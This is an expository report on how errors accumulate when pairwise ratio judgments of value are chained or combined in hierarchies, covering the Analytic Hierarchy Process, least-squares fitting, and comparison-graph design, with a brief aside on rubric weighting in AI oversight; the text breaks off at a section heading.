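# How error compounds when value judgments are chained through hierarchical comparisons

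## From local comparisons to a global ranking

People often need to rank many things by value, such as grant applications, medical treatments, research projects, or answers written by an AI system. Few people can rank a long list all at once, so a common method is to ask them to compare two items at a time and then calculate the ranking from these *pairwise comparisons*. An ordinal comparison records only which item is better, while a cardinal comparison also records the size of the difference. The cardinal form that matters most for questions of value is the *ratio judgment*, such as "A is worth three times as much as B".

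The arithmetic that combines the judgments also combines their errors. A judge who overstates one ratio also overstates every conclusion drawn from it, and a ranking of fifty items can use hundreds of ratios. Whether the errors accumulate or cancel depends on the kind of error the judges make and on which pairs they compare.

### Why two at a time

Comparisons are made in pairs partly because human attention is limited. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that a person can compare about seven things at once, give or take two. Thomas Saaty, the mathematician who developed the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), relied on Miller's number. In *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (1977), he proposed breaking large problems into small clusters and comparing the members of each cluster pair by pair.

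Scoring items one by one avoids the same limit, but only if all judges use the scale in the same way and stay consistent from day to day, which is hard to arrange. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes an image-rating study that needed eight extra experiments to bring the scores from seven sessions onto one scale.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the two approaches in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people per task. Some people saw pairs and picked the larger item; the rest put a number on each item, and the researchers converted those numbers into orderings. For distances between cities, the people who compared pairs got 17% of the orderings wrong, against 46% for the people who gave numbers. For the areas of circles,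 the figures were 6% and 18%. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks. People presumably don't compare two items by scoring each one and checking which score is higher, because comparing would then be no faster or more accurate than scoring.

Pairwise comparison had a smaller advantage on matters of opinion. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, had no correct answers, so Shah and colleagues measured how often people disagreed with one another. Disagreement on the taglines was 29% with pairs and 31% with scores. On the search results, it was 22% with pairs and 27% with scores. A choice between two items also carries only one bit of information, much less than a score out of 100 can.

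Pairwise comparison has a weakness too, because it makes irrelevant differences between the two items easy to notice. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used language models as judges and rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The models' preferences switched in about 35% of cases when they compared pairs, and in 9% when they scored each answer separately.

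### Four projects

Suppose a small foundation wants to rank four projects with these true values: mosquito nets (20), a village well (10), school meals (5) and a library (1). Its programme officer does not know the values and offers four ratio judgments.

| Comparison | Judged ratio | True ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets to well | 3 | 2 | +0.41 |
| Well to meals | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Meals to library | 4 | 5 | −0.22 |
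| Nets to library | 12 | 20 | −0.51 |

The officer puts the nets above the well, the well above the meals, and the meals above the library. The officer also puts the nets above the library, so the judgments are *transitive*. If the officer had put the library above the nets, the four judgments would form a cycle, and no ranking could be consistent with all of them.

*Consistency* is a stricter property. It holds when the ratios multiply correctly, so that A-to-B times B-to-C equals A-to-C. Here they do not. Going through the well and the meals, the nets should be worth 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 libraries, and the officer's direct judgment was 12. Real judgments fail in the same way. In one of Saaty's examples, about the wealth that nations bring to their world influence, the United States rates 4 times the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union 7 times China. That implies 28 for the United States against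 China, but the recorded judgment is 9. (Nine is the top of Saaty's scale, so nobody could have entered 28.)

The officer's judgments can be drawn as a *comparison graph*, with projects as points and comparisons as links between them. Here the links form a ring. Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov (2024), in *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data*, prove that the standard way of fitting values to such data has a unique answer exactly when the graph is connected, meaning that a path of links joins every pair of items. Connecting four projects takes at least three links, and comparing every pair takes six. If the officer had compared only nets with the well and meals with the library, no calculation could show whether the well is worth more than the meals.

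Three links in a row connect all the items but cannot contradict one another. The fourth link adds a second route from nets to library, which reveals that the two routes give different values, 24 and 12. This is also a reason to pair items freely rather than compare each one with a fixed reference item. Sempere (2021), in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, presents a web tool that asks people how much more valuable one item is than another, and points out that using a single reference item hides the contradictions, even though a different reference item might have produced different answers.

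Least squares, the method Singh and colleagues study, picks the values that minimize the total squared gap between fitted and judged differences. Applied to the logarithms of the officer's ratios, it spreads the disagreement evenly over the four links and gives the nets a value of 14.3 libraries. The fitted ratios all agree with one another, but 14.3 is further from the true value of 20 than the chain's estimate of 24. Least squares does better on average when the errors are random, but that doesn't guarantee a better result for any one ranking.

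### Why logarithms

Averaging the logarithms of ratios avoids a contradiction that can arise from averaging the ratios themselves when judges disagree. Suppose one judge values the nets at 4 times the well, and another values the well at 4 times the nets. The nets-to-well ratios are 4 and ¼, which average to 2.125, so the nets come out 2.125 times as valuable as the well. But averaging the well-to-nets ratios makes the well 2.125 times as valuable as the nets. The logarithms of 4 and ¼ are equal and opposite, so they average to zero, which is the logarithm of 1, and the nets and the well come out equal in value.

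Logarithms also turn multiplication along a path into addition. The *log error* of a judgment is the logarithm of the judged ratio minus the logarithm of the true one, as in the last column of the table (with natural logarithms). The first three log errors add up to +0.18, the logarithm of 1.2, and 24 is indeed 1.2 times the true 20. In symbols, Saaty writes a judged ratio as the true ratio of two weights times an error factor, *a*ᵢⱼ = (*w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ) × εᵢⱼ. Taking logarithms gives

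log *a*ᵢⱼ = log *w*ᵢ − log *w*ⱼ + log εᵢⱼ,

a difference between two values plus an error. If that error averages zero, this is the model that Singh and colleagues analyse, and the ordinary statistics of sums applies. The price is that every item must have positive value. A harmful project has no logarithm, and Sempere's tool assumes that the list contains none.

Repeated ordinal judgments can also produce a numerical scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is μᵢ/(μᵢ + μⱼ), where μ is an item's merit. If judges choose the nets over the well three times in four, the nets get three times the merit. This ratio reflects how reliably people pick the nets, which may be a poor guide to how much more the nets are worth. For example, almost everyone prefers twenty dollars to ten, so the model would assign twenty dollars far more than twice the merit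 of ten.

### Random and systematic error

The officer in the example overestimated some ratios and underestimated others, so the errors partly cancelled. Suppose instead that the officer habitually overestimates every ratio by 50%. The three links become 3, 3 and 7.5. Because all the errors are in the same direction, none of them cancel, and the chain values the nets at 67.5 libraries, more than three times the correct figure.

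In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of the error. The strategy scholar Olivier Sibony gives the example of people guessing how long a kitchen renovation will take. Nearly all guess too low, which is bias, and their guesses differ, which is noise. This report uses the corresponding terms *systematic error* and *random error*, where random error averages to zero.

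No one can tell from a single judgment whether its error is random. Kahneman says in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that noise is a statistical property of many judgments, so it makes no sense to blame it for the error in a particular one. Whether an error is random or systematic can also depend on the setting. An officer who always stretches ratios makes a systematic error in every chain they build alone. On a large panel where other members compress their ratios, the same habit is part of the scatter, which averaging reduces.

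### Two operations under one name

"Chaining" value judgments can mean multiplying ratios along a path of items, as in the step from nets to library. It can also mean multiplying weights down a hierarchy of criteria and then adding the results across its branches. Suppose the foundation's board judges health three times as important as education, which gives the two criteria weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Under each criterion, the projects have *local weights* that add up to 1. A project's *composite weight* is its local weight under health times 0.75 plus its local weight under education times 0.25.

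| Project | Health (0.75) | Education (0.25) | Composite weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Well | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| School meals | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Library | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

On a path, doubling any one ratio doubles the ratio between the ends. In the hierarchy, an error in a local weight has a smaller effect on the composite weight. For example, overstating the library's education weight by 0.10 adds only 0.025 to its composite weight. An error in the criteria weights affects all four projects. If the board should have judged health and education equally important, the correct composite weights are 0.30 for the nets, 0.275 for the meals, 0.225 for the library and 0.20 for the well, and the well drops from second place to last.

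AHP uses both operations. It derives local weights from ratio judgments within each level, then multiplies and adds between levels. Relative-value elicitation, in which people estimate how much more one thing is worth than another, depends mainly on paths. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, for instance, six researchers from the effective altruism movement used an app to value 15 very different documents this way.

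AI oversight also uses both comparison graphs, whose links come from choices between pairs of answers, and hierarchies, which come from grading rubrics. An *overseer* is the person or model whose judgments are used to evaluate or train an AI system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes *scalable oversight* as the problem of correctly rewarding the intended behaviour even when humans cannot efficiently judge it. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on software specifications, gives each criterion a weight of 1, 2 or 3 relative to its neighbours. If a group has three criteria weighted 2, 1 and 3, work that satisfies only the first and last scores 5/6, or 0.833, for that group. *RubricsTree* (2026), a rubric for AI health assistants, divides each branch's weight equally among its parts, so a single check's weight is the product of the shares on the path down to it. A check with one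 sibling gets half of its branch's weight and a check with nine siblings gets a tenth, so the designers set the weights by how finely they divide each topic, without judging importance directly.

### What counts as error

The four-project example assumed that true values exist. That assumption is harmless for distances between cities, but it is far from obvious that there is a true ratio between the value of a library and the value of a well. If there isn't, "error" has to be defined against some other standard.

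One standard is the truth, where there is one. Sibony observes that if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) extends this reasoning to judges who pass different sentences for the same crime. The economist John Kay rejects the extension in *Book Review* (2021). He argues that sentencing serves deterrence, retribution and reform all at once, so two judges who weigh those goals differently need not have made a mistake. He also denies that the judges' average sentence has any special authority. His objection seems right for disagreements about the goals themselves, but it does not excuse a judge who would sentence the same case differently on another day for no reason.

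That kind of lapse calls for a standard inside the judge, either the person's average answer or their considered view, and these can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the philosopher John Rawls's account of *considered judgments*, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly. Someone who gives the same hasty answer ten times has a very stable average but may have no considered judgment behind it. The entry notes that even a considered judgment can be badly mistaken.

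A third standard is agreement with other judges, which is common in AI research because it is easy to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and scored AI models by their agreement with the researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 reached 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points on this test whenever it disagreed with them.

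An experiment on kidney transplants shows how far these standards can diverge. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain twenty years, had no elderly dependent and had waited three. Participants chose the first patient in 53% of responses and the second in 47%. Yet on average, each person gave their own more frequent answer about 86% of the time. Nearly half of the responses were therefore errors when measured against the majority's choice, but only about one in seven when measured against each person's usual choice. Asking each person more often and averaging their answers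 would reduce the second error rate but leave the split between people roughly unchanged.

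## How error grows along a chain

A chain multiplies ratios, so the log errors of its links add up. If a judge compares neighbouring items along a chain of *k* links, the log error in the inferred ratio between the two ends is

*E* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₖ,

where *e*ᵢ is the log error of link *i*. The size of *E* depends on how the individual errors relate to one another. Compared with a single link, ten links can leave the log error unchanged, roughly triple it, or multiply it by ten.

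### Independent random errors

Suppose each link's log error averages zero, has standard deviation *s*, and is independent of the others. Variances of independent errors add, so *E* has variance *ks*² and standard deviation *s*√*k*. Quadrupling the chain's length only doubles the typical log error, because overestimates partly cancel underestimates. Singh and colleagues find the same build-up in least-squares estimates when the comparisons form a single path. Items in the middle of the path also get more precise values than items at its ends.

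If *s* is 0.3, for example, a single judgment is typically off by a factor of *e*^0.3, or 1.35, so a true ratio of 3 is usually judged to be between about 2.2 and 4. After ten links, the standard deviation is 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, a factor of about 2.6. The 95% range is 1.96 standard deviations, or a factor of about 6.4, either way. If the true ratio between the ends is 1,000, the estimate will fall between about 160 and 6,400 in 95% of cases. This range is much narrower than in the worst case, where ten typical errors in the same direction would multiply to a factor of 20.

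The 95% figure assumes that *E* follows a bell curve. Van den Honert (1996), in *The Effect of Uncertain Pairwise Comparative Judgements in the Multiplicative AHP*, defends that assumption for a version of AHP that multiplies judgments together. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many errors tend towards a bell curve even if the individual errors do not follow one. He also gives a way to estimate *s*, which is to ask the judge for the lowest and highest answers they would consider and divide the difference between the natural logarithms of those answers by four. An officer who answers 3 but would consider anything from 1.6 to 5.5 has an *s* of about 0.3.

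Using the same *s* for every link assumes that errors are proportional to the things compared. Research on perception offers some support for this. Ishizaka's *Clusters and pivots for evaluating a large number of alternatives in AHP* cites Ernst Weber's nineteenth-century finding that people could tell 2 grams of sugar in a cup of tea from 4, but not from 3. Starting from 10 grams, they could not detect 2 extra grams but could detect 10. It is less clear whether judgments of value work like judgments of sweetness.

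Repetition reduces independent errors. If the judge makes *m* independent judgments of each link, the variance falls to *ks*²/*m*. A ten-link chain therefore needs ten judgments per link, or a hundred in all, to be as precise as one direct judgment.

### A bias in every link

If every link has the same log error *b*, the total over *k* links is *kb*. A judge who overestimates each ratio by 5% has a *b* of 0.049, and after ten links the answer is 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63 times too high. The typical random error after ten links is larger, a factor of 2.6, but bias grows in proportion to *k* and random error only in proportion to √*k*. The two are equal when *kb* = *s*√*k*, which gives *k* = (*s*/*b*)², or about 38 links, where each is a factor of about 6.4.

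Reducing the random error in each link means that accumulated bias exceeds accumulated random error after fewer links. Averaging nine independent judges with the same bias cuts *s* from 0.3 to 0.1 but leaves *b* unchanged, so bias becomes the larger error after about four links.

In Saaty's comparison of national wealth, judgments of 4 for the United States over the Soviet Union and 7 for the Soviet Union over China implied a ratio of 28 between the United States and China. Saaty checked the results against gross national product in 1972, which was $1,167 billion for the United States, $635 billion for the Soviet Union and $120 billion for China. The true ratios were 1.8 and 5.3, which give 9.7 between the United States and China. Because both judgments were too high, their product was nearly three times the true ratio. The direct judgment of 9 between the United States and China was close,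 though the scale's upper limit may have helped.

Error from a judge's bias accumulates only if the bias pushes every link the same way along the chain. If a judge exaggerates the lead of the more valuable item, all the errors push upwards in a chain running from most to least valuable. In a chain from nets to library to well, where the library is the least valuable, the same judge overstates the lead of both the nets and the well over the library, and the two errors pull the nets-to-well ratio in opposite directions. Similarly, if a judge favours whichever item comes first, switching the order in half the links cancels the effect.

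### Correlated errors

Errors can average zero over many judges and still not be independent within one judge's chain. Let every pair of links have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances, and *k* links have *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρ*s*². The total is

Var(*E*) = *ks*²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

A natural cause is that judges have different habits. Suppose each judge leans up or down by a fixed amount on every link and also makes independent errors, and that the leans average zero across judges. If the leans account for a fraction ρ of the variance of a single judgment, the formula above follows. For long chains, the standard deviation is approximately *ks*√ρ, which grows in proportion to the chain's length, as a bias does.

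The table gives the typical factor of error when *s* = 0.3. In the random-error columns, about two-thirds of chains have a smaller error than the one shown.

| Links | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.1 | Constant 5% bias, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.63 |
| 38 | 6.4 | 55 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 20,000 | 132 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be easy to miss. It corresponds to judges being biased by about 10% per link, each in their own direction. Van den Honert warns that assuming independence probably understates the variance. He suggests measuring the correlations by swapping one option for a series of variants and having the judge redo the comparisons each time, which few people will have the patience to do. An easier remedy is to give each link to a different judge, so that no one person's bias affects the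 whole chain. This restores the √*k* law, provided the judges don't share biases.

### Errors in the items

So far the errors have belonged to comparisons. A judge can also have a mistaken view of an item and apply it in every comparison involving that item. Write *u*ᵢ for the log error in the judge's view of item *i*. The error in comparing item *i* with the next one is *u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ₊₁, and along the chain these add up to

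(*u*₀ − *u*₁) + (*u*₁ − *u*₂) + … + (*u*ₖ₋₁ − *u*ₖ) = *u*₀ − *u*ₖ.

Every error in the middle of the chain appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the errors at the two ends remain. For example, suppose the foundation's officer believes the well is worth 15 when its true value is 10. The nets (20) then look 1.33 times as valuable as the well, and the well looks 3 times as valuable as the school meals (5), when both ratios should be 2. Multiplying the two wrong ratios still gives 4, the correct ratio of nets to meals.

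The error cancels only if the mistaken view stays the same from one link to the next. Van den Honert gives the example of someone who prefers coffee to orange juice after a convivial dinner but prefers orange juice after exercise on a hot day. If the person judges the whole chain while thirsty, and the juice is in the middle, the thirst doesn't affect the ratio between the two ends. If they judge one link before exercising and the next one after, the thirst does affect the ratio. It also has its full effect when the juice is at an end of the chain.

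The error of a single judgment is therefore not enough to predict the error of a chain. If *s* = 0.3 and all of the variance comes from independent item errors, a ten-link chain is typically off by a factor of 1.35, the same as one link. If half of the variance comes from comparisons instead, the factor is about 2.0, and if all of it does, the factor is 2.6. Item errors also produce perfectly consistent ratios, so a consistency check cannot find them.

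### Compressed ratios

Some people systematically understate large ratios. The psychologist S. S. Stevens found that the perceived strength of a stimulus often grows as a power of its physical strength. If the same holds for ratios of value, a judge perceives a true ratio *r* as *r*ᵃ, which understates large ratios when *a* is below 1. With *a* = 0.8, the judge perceives a true ratio of 1,000 as 1,000^0.8, or about 250.

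Splitting the comparison into links doesn't change this compression. Ten doublings make a ratio of 1,024. The judge reads each doubling as 1.74, and multiplying ten of those gives 256, the same answer as judging 1,024 directly. In general, the log error is (*a* − 1) log *R*, where *R* is the true ratio between the ends, so it doesn't depend on the number of links, *k*. For a ten-link chain spanning a factor of 1,000, compression makes the answer too low by a factor of four, which is larger than the typical random error, a factor of 2.6. A judge's answers for one pair with a known ratio would be enough to estimate *a* and correct the compression, but such pairs are rare in questions of value.

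Saaty proved that ratio judgments which multiply consistently can recover only a power of the true scale. He cited Stevens's exponents, which range from 0.3 for loudness to 4 for electric shock, but expected an exponent of 1 where people judge from knowledge rather than their senses. His examples don't settle whether the exponent is 1 in such cases. In a test on distances from Philadelphia, the fitted weights put Tokyo 14.7 times as far away as Montreal, but the true ratio is 18.6. In the wealth example, the fitted ratio of the United States to China was about 20, twice the true figure.

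Under a power law, a chain of judgments gives the same result as a direct judgment. Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) tested whether this holds for loudness. Ten listeners, including the two experimenters, adjusted a tone until it sounded two, three or six times as loud as a reference. They also doubled the loudness and then tripled the result, and did the same in the opposite order. The order made no significant difference in 17 of 19 tests. But the two-step adjustments gave a different result from the direct sixfold adjustment in 16 of the 17 cases where the comparison was valid. For the seven listeners whose results the experimenters averaged, doubling and tripling overshot "six times as loud" by about 5 decibels and also overshot "seven times as loud".

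A fixed overshoot in each adjustment could explain both findings. Two successive adjustments would include it twice, in either order, and a single adjustment would include it once. In the growth laws, this overshoot is a bias per link on top of any compression. If the judged log ratio of a link is *b* + *a* log *r*, a chain of *k* links gives *kb* + *a* log *R*. Other explanations are possible, and Ellermeier and Faulhammer worried that comparing one adjustment with two in a row might create an artefact.

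Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri, in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, apply this point to AHP. They replace the true ratio in Saaty's model with a distorted one, keep the random error, and estimate both from an experiment on ratio judgments. Most of the inconsistency in their data came from the distortion. A pure power law creates no inconsistency, so the distortion must have had a different shape. If judgments of value behave the same way, the √*k* law omits an important part of the error.

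### Why the average product is too high

Suppose a judge is equally likely to double or halve each true ratio. Over two links, the four equally likely outcomes are 4, 1, 1 and ¼ times the truth. The median is correct, but the mean is 1.56 times the truth, because overestimates can grow without limit while underestimates cannot fall below zero.

When the log errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the median of the product is correct, but its mean is too high by a factor of *e*^(*ks*²/2). For *s* = 0.3, this factor is 1.05 for one link and 1.57 for ten. About 68% of ten-link chains would give an answer below that mean.

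When the members of a panel each work through the same ten-link chain, the ordinary average of their answers approaches a number 57% above the truth as the panel grows. Averaging the logarithms of the answers, or taking the median, avoids this bias.

### Chains of preferences

An ordinal chain has no ratios to multiply, so people often multiply probabilities instead. A chain of ten comparisons orders eleven items. If each comparison has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole order is correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

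The 0.60 probability that all ten comparisons are right is a minimum for the probability that the first item is really better than the last. If all ten are right, the first item must be better by transitivity. It can also be better when one or two comparisons are wrong, and it usually will be, because judges mostly confuse items that are close in value.

Suppose a judge estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbours in a chain of eleven items evenly spaced in log value, and random error reverses neighbours 5% of the time. Neighbours must then be 1.64 standard deviations of a single judgment's error apart, and the ends 16.4. The random error of the whole ten-link chain is only √10, or 3.2, of the same standard deviations, so adding up the ten judged log ratios would put the ends in the wrong order about once in ten million attempts. As a chain gets longer, the distance between its ends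 grows faster than the random error, so their judged order becomes more reliable even though the estimate of their ratio becomes less exact.

The figure of 0.60 also depends on the errors being independent. If the errors always occur together, the chance that all ten comparisons are right is 0.95, but in the remaining cases the judge gets the entire order backwards. If it isn't known how the errors are related, the chance of ten correct comparisons could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

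### Saaty's linked clusters

Saaty proposed a chain to compare very different things on a scale that stops at 9. He wrote in 1977 that people who want to compare atoms with stars naturally put objects of intermediate size between them. His method sorts the objects into clusters whose range fits the scale, and uses the largest object in one cluster as the smallest in the next. This shared object, or *pivot*, converts the weights of one cluster into the units of the other. According to Ishizaka, *n* clusters extend the scale's upper limit from 9 to 9ⁿ, so three clusters can span a factor of 729.

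Super Decisions' *Extending the 1-9 Scale to 1-∞*, a set of teaching slides on AHP, has an example with fruit.

| Cluster | Smallest item | Middle item | Largest item | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cherry tomato, 0.07 | Small green tomato, 0.28 | Lime, 0.65 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Lime, 0.08 | Grapefruit, 0.22 | Honeydew, 0.70 | 8.8 |
| 3 | Honeydew, 0.10 | Small watermelon, 0.30 | Large watermelon, 0.60 | 6.0 |

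According to the slides, multiplying the last column makes the large watermelon worth 487.7 cherry tomatoes. Four digits are too many, because rounding the three smallest weights to two decimals could by itself move the answer anywhere between about 410 and 590.

The clusters form a three-link chain, so the growth laws apply. If each cluster's end-to-end ratio has an independent log error of 0.3, the total log error has a standard deviation of 0.52. The answer is then typically off by a factor of 1.7, with a 95% range from about 180 to 1,350. Compression would cause a larger error. If the judge's exponent were 0.8, the true ratio would be about 2,300, and using more clusters would not bring the answer closer to it.

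Still, the realistic alternative, a direct comparison on Saaty's scale, is worse. The judge could enter at most 9 for watermelon against cherry tomato, about 1/54 of the chain's answer. Even on an unlimited scale, a chain can reduce error if people judge large ratios less precisely than small ones. Suppose a judgment's random error has two independent parts, a fixed one of 0.3 and another equal to 0.2 times the true log ratio. Judging a ratio of 488 directly would then be off by a typical factor of 3.6. Three or four equal links would reduce this factor to 2.4, but with ten links it would rise to 2.8, because each link adds its own fixed error.

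Saaty tried a related form of clustering on the distances from Philadelphia to six cities. He grouped the cities into three pairs, compared the pairs with one another, and then compared the two cities within each pair. This took six comparisons instead of fifteen. The estimated ratio of Tokyo's distance to Montreal's was about 22, compared with 14.7 from the full set of comparisons and a true value of 18.6. Clustering was slightly more accurate here, though a single example is weak evidence.

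Ishizaka warns that an inaccurate comparison involving a pivot affects every item in its cluster, and that overusing clusters removes the redundant comparisons that would reveal mistakes. If the judge overstates the honeydew's size relative to the lime, both watermelons come out too large relative to the tomatoes. An error in the judge's view of the lime itself would cancel, but only if the lime looks the same to the judge when it is the largest fruit in a cluster as when it is the smallest. The judge could test this with one extra comparison, between a grapefruit and a small green tomato directly. The weights imply that the grapefruit is 6.4 times the size of the tomato, which is within Saaty's scale.

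## How the pattern of comparisons changes the error

A chain has only one route between any two items, so the estimated ratio of their values includes the error from every link on that route. A second route gives a second estimate of the same ratio. If the errors are random and independent, combining the two estimates gives a more precise answer than either alone.

### Combining two routes

The foundation officer's ring of judgments gave two nets-to-library ratios, 12 directly and 24 through the well and the meals. If the errors are independent, the logs of these ratios have variances of *s*² and 3*s*². The most precise average weights each estimate by the reciprocal of its variance, so the direct judgment gets three times the weight of the chain. The combined ratio is 12^0.75 × 24^0.25 = 14.3, which is the least-squares answer from the original example. Its log has a variance of 0.75*s*²,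 lower than either estimate's variance.

Error variances combine like electrical resistances. Suppose each comparison is a resistor of 1 ohm. Resistances in series add up, as variances do along a chain. For resistors in parallel, the reciprocals add up, so a direct link of 1 ohm in parallel with a chain of 3 ohms gives 1/(1 + ⅓) = 0.75 ohms. The *effective resistance* between two items is the resistance of the whole network measured between them. *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements* (2009) gives the general theorem that the error variance of the best estimate equals the effective resistance, here in units of *s*².

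An extra comparison never raises the effective resistance between any two items. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, prove that the single addition that most reduces a pair's resistance is a direct comparison of that pair, which lowers it from *R* to *R*/(1 + *R*). One direct comparison between the ends of a seven-link chain cuts the variance from 7*s*² to 0.875*s*².

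Least squares also gives the geometric mean of the results from every *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects all the items without forming a loop. The officer's ring contains four spanning trees, one for each link that could be left out. Three include the direct link and give a nets-to-library ratio of 12, and the fourth gives 24. Their geometric mean is again 14.3. According to *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026), this equivalence holds for every connected comparison graph. A chain has only one spanning tree, which contains every judgment, whereas a graph with all 28 pairs of eight items has 262,144, and each judgment appears in a quarter of them.

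### The Laplacian

Series and parallel rules are not enough for every graph. The general method uses a table of numbers called the *Laplacian*, with one row and one column per item. Each diagonal entry counts the comparisons that involve the item, and each other entry is minus the number of comparisons between the two items. For the officer's ring it is:

| | Nets | Well | Meals | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
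| **Nets** | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Well** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Meals** | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Library** | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Least squares chooses log values *x* so that each item's fitted log ratios to its comparison partners have the same total as its judged log ratios. This condition is *Lx* = *S*, where *L* is the Laplacian and *S* is the list of judged totals. Every row of *L* sums to zero because adding the same amount to all the log values leaves the ratios unchanged. *L* therefore has no inverse, but its *pseudo-inverse*, *L*⁺, gives the solution whose log values sum to zero, *x* = *L*⁺*S*.

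Singh and colleagues show that the variances and covariances of these estimates are *s*²*L*⁺. The variance of the fitted log ratio between items *i* and *j* is then

Var(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) = *s*²(*L*⁺ᵢᵢ + *L*⁺ⱼⱼ − 2*L*⁺ᵢⱼ),

and the expression in brackets is the effective resistance. In the ring, the diagonal entries of *L*⁺ are 5/16 and the entry for nets and library is −1/16, which gives 0.75 as before. The judges' answers do not appear in the formula, so someone planning a survey can compare the precision of different designs before asking a single question.

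### Eight items and 28 comparisons

Comparing every pair of eight items once takes 28 judgments. The table shows the effect of distributing 28 judgments in other patterns. A star compares one central item with each of the others, and a wheel also compares neighboring outer items to form a ring. The last two columns give the variance of a fitted log ratio in units of *s*².

| Pattern | Links | Judgments per link | Average pair | Worst pair |
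|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 7 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Knockout tournament | 7 | 4 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Ring | 8 | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Star | 7 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Wheel | 14 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| All pairs | 28 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the path, four judgments reduce the variance of each link to *s*²/4, so the seven links between the ends add up to 1.75*s*². Two outer items of the star are two links apart, so the variance between them is 0.5*s*². With all pairs, any two items have one direct link and six two-link routes through the other items. The links among those six other items carry no current, because all six are at the same voltage. The reciprocals of the routes' resistances therefore add up to 1 + 6 × ½ = 4, and the variance is 0.25*s*². With *s* = 0.3, the estimated ratio between the worst pair is typically off by a factor of 1.49 on the path, 1.24 on the star and 1.16 with all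 pairs.

The 28 judgments along the path compare its two ends less precisely than one direct comparison would, with a variance of 1.75*s*² instead of *s*². Adding a 29th judgment to one of the existing links would lower the variance only to 1.70*s*², while using it to compare the two ends directly would lower the variance to 0.64*s*².

These figures treat repeated judgments of the same pair as independent, which understates the error of the path and the star. Someone who answers the same question four times will probably remember the first answer. The all-pairs design asks 28 different questions, so its advantage is probably larger than the figures show.

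Singh and colleagues compared the same six patterns for between 4 and 512 items, again with equal numbers of comparisons. The path was the least precise and got worse fastest as items were added. The complete graph, which compares every pair, was the most precise, and the star, wheel and knockout came close to it. For 512 items, comparing every pair takes 130,816 judgments, and the estimated difference between any two items has a variance of about 0.004*s*². If the same number of judgments were spread evenly along a path, with 256 on each link, the variance of the difference between the two ends would be about 2*s*².

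The choice of which items to compare can matter more than the number of comparisons. Singh and colleagues prove that precision depends on the number of comparisons on the least-compared link of the best spanning tree, which is the tree where that number is highest. Suppose four items form a path, and judges compare the first pair a million times, the middle pair once, and the last pair a million times. Every item has been in at least a million comparisons, but the variance of the estimated difference between the first and last items is still slightly above *s*².

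Extra routes also limit some kinds of bias. Suppose a judge overstates the lead of the better item by a log error *b* in every comparison. On a path from best to worst, the total bias between the ends is 7*b*, however often the judge repeats each comparison. Comparing all pairs and fitting by least squares reduces it to 1.75*b*. A 5% bias per judgment would make the final ratio 41% too high on the path and 9% too high with all pairs. No pattern of comparisons corrects a fixed mistake about an item, or compression that follows a power law, because every route then gives the same wrong answer.

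The best pattern also depends on what the ranking is for. Comparing items near the bottom helps little if the goal is to find only the best item. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek propose a rule that updates the ranking after each answer, then compares the current leader with the highest-ranked item it has not yet been compared with. In simulations with 15 items and *s* = 0.3, this rule found the best item 68% of the time after 30 comparisons, while a rule designed to estimate all the values precisely found it 61% of the time. Comparing all 105 pairs identified the best item 76% of the time, but the leader-focused rule reached 75% after 45 comparisons.

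### Why a tree leaves nothing to check

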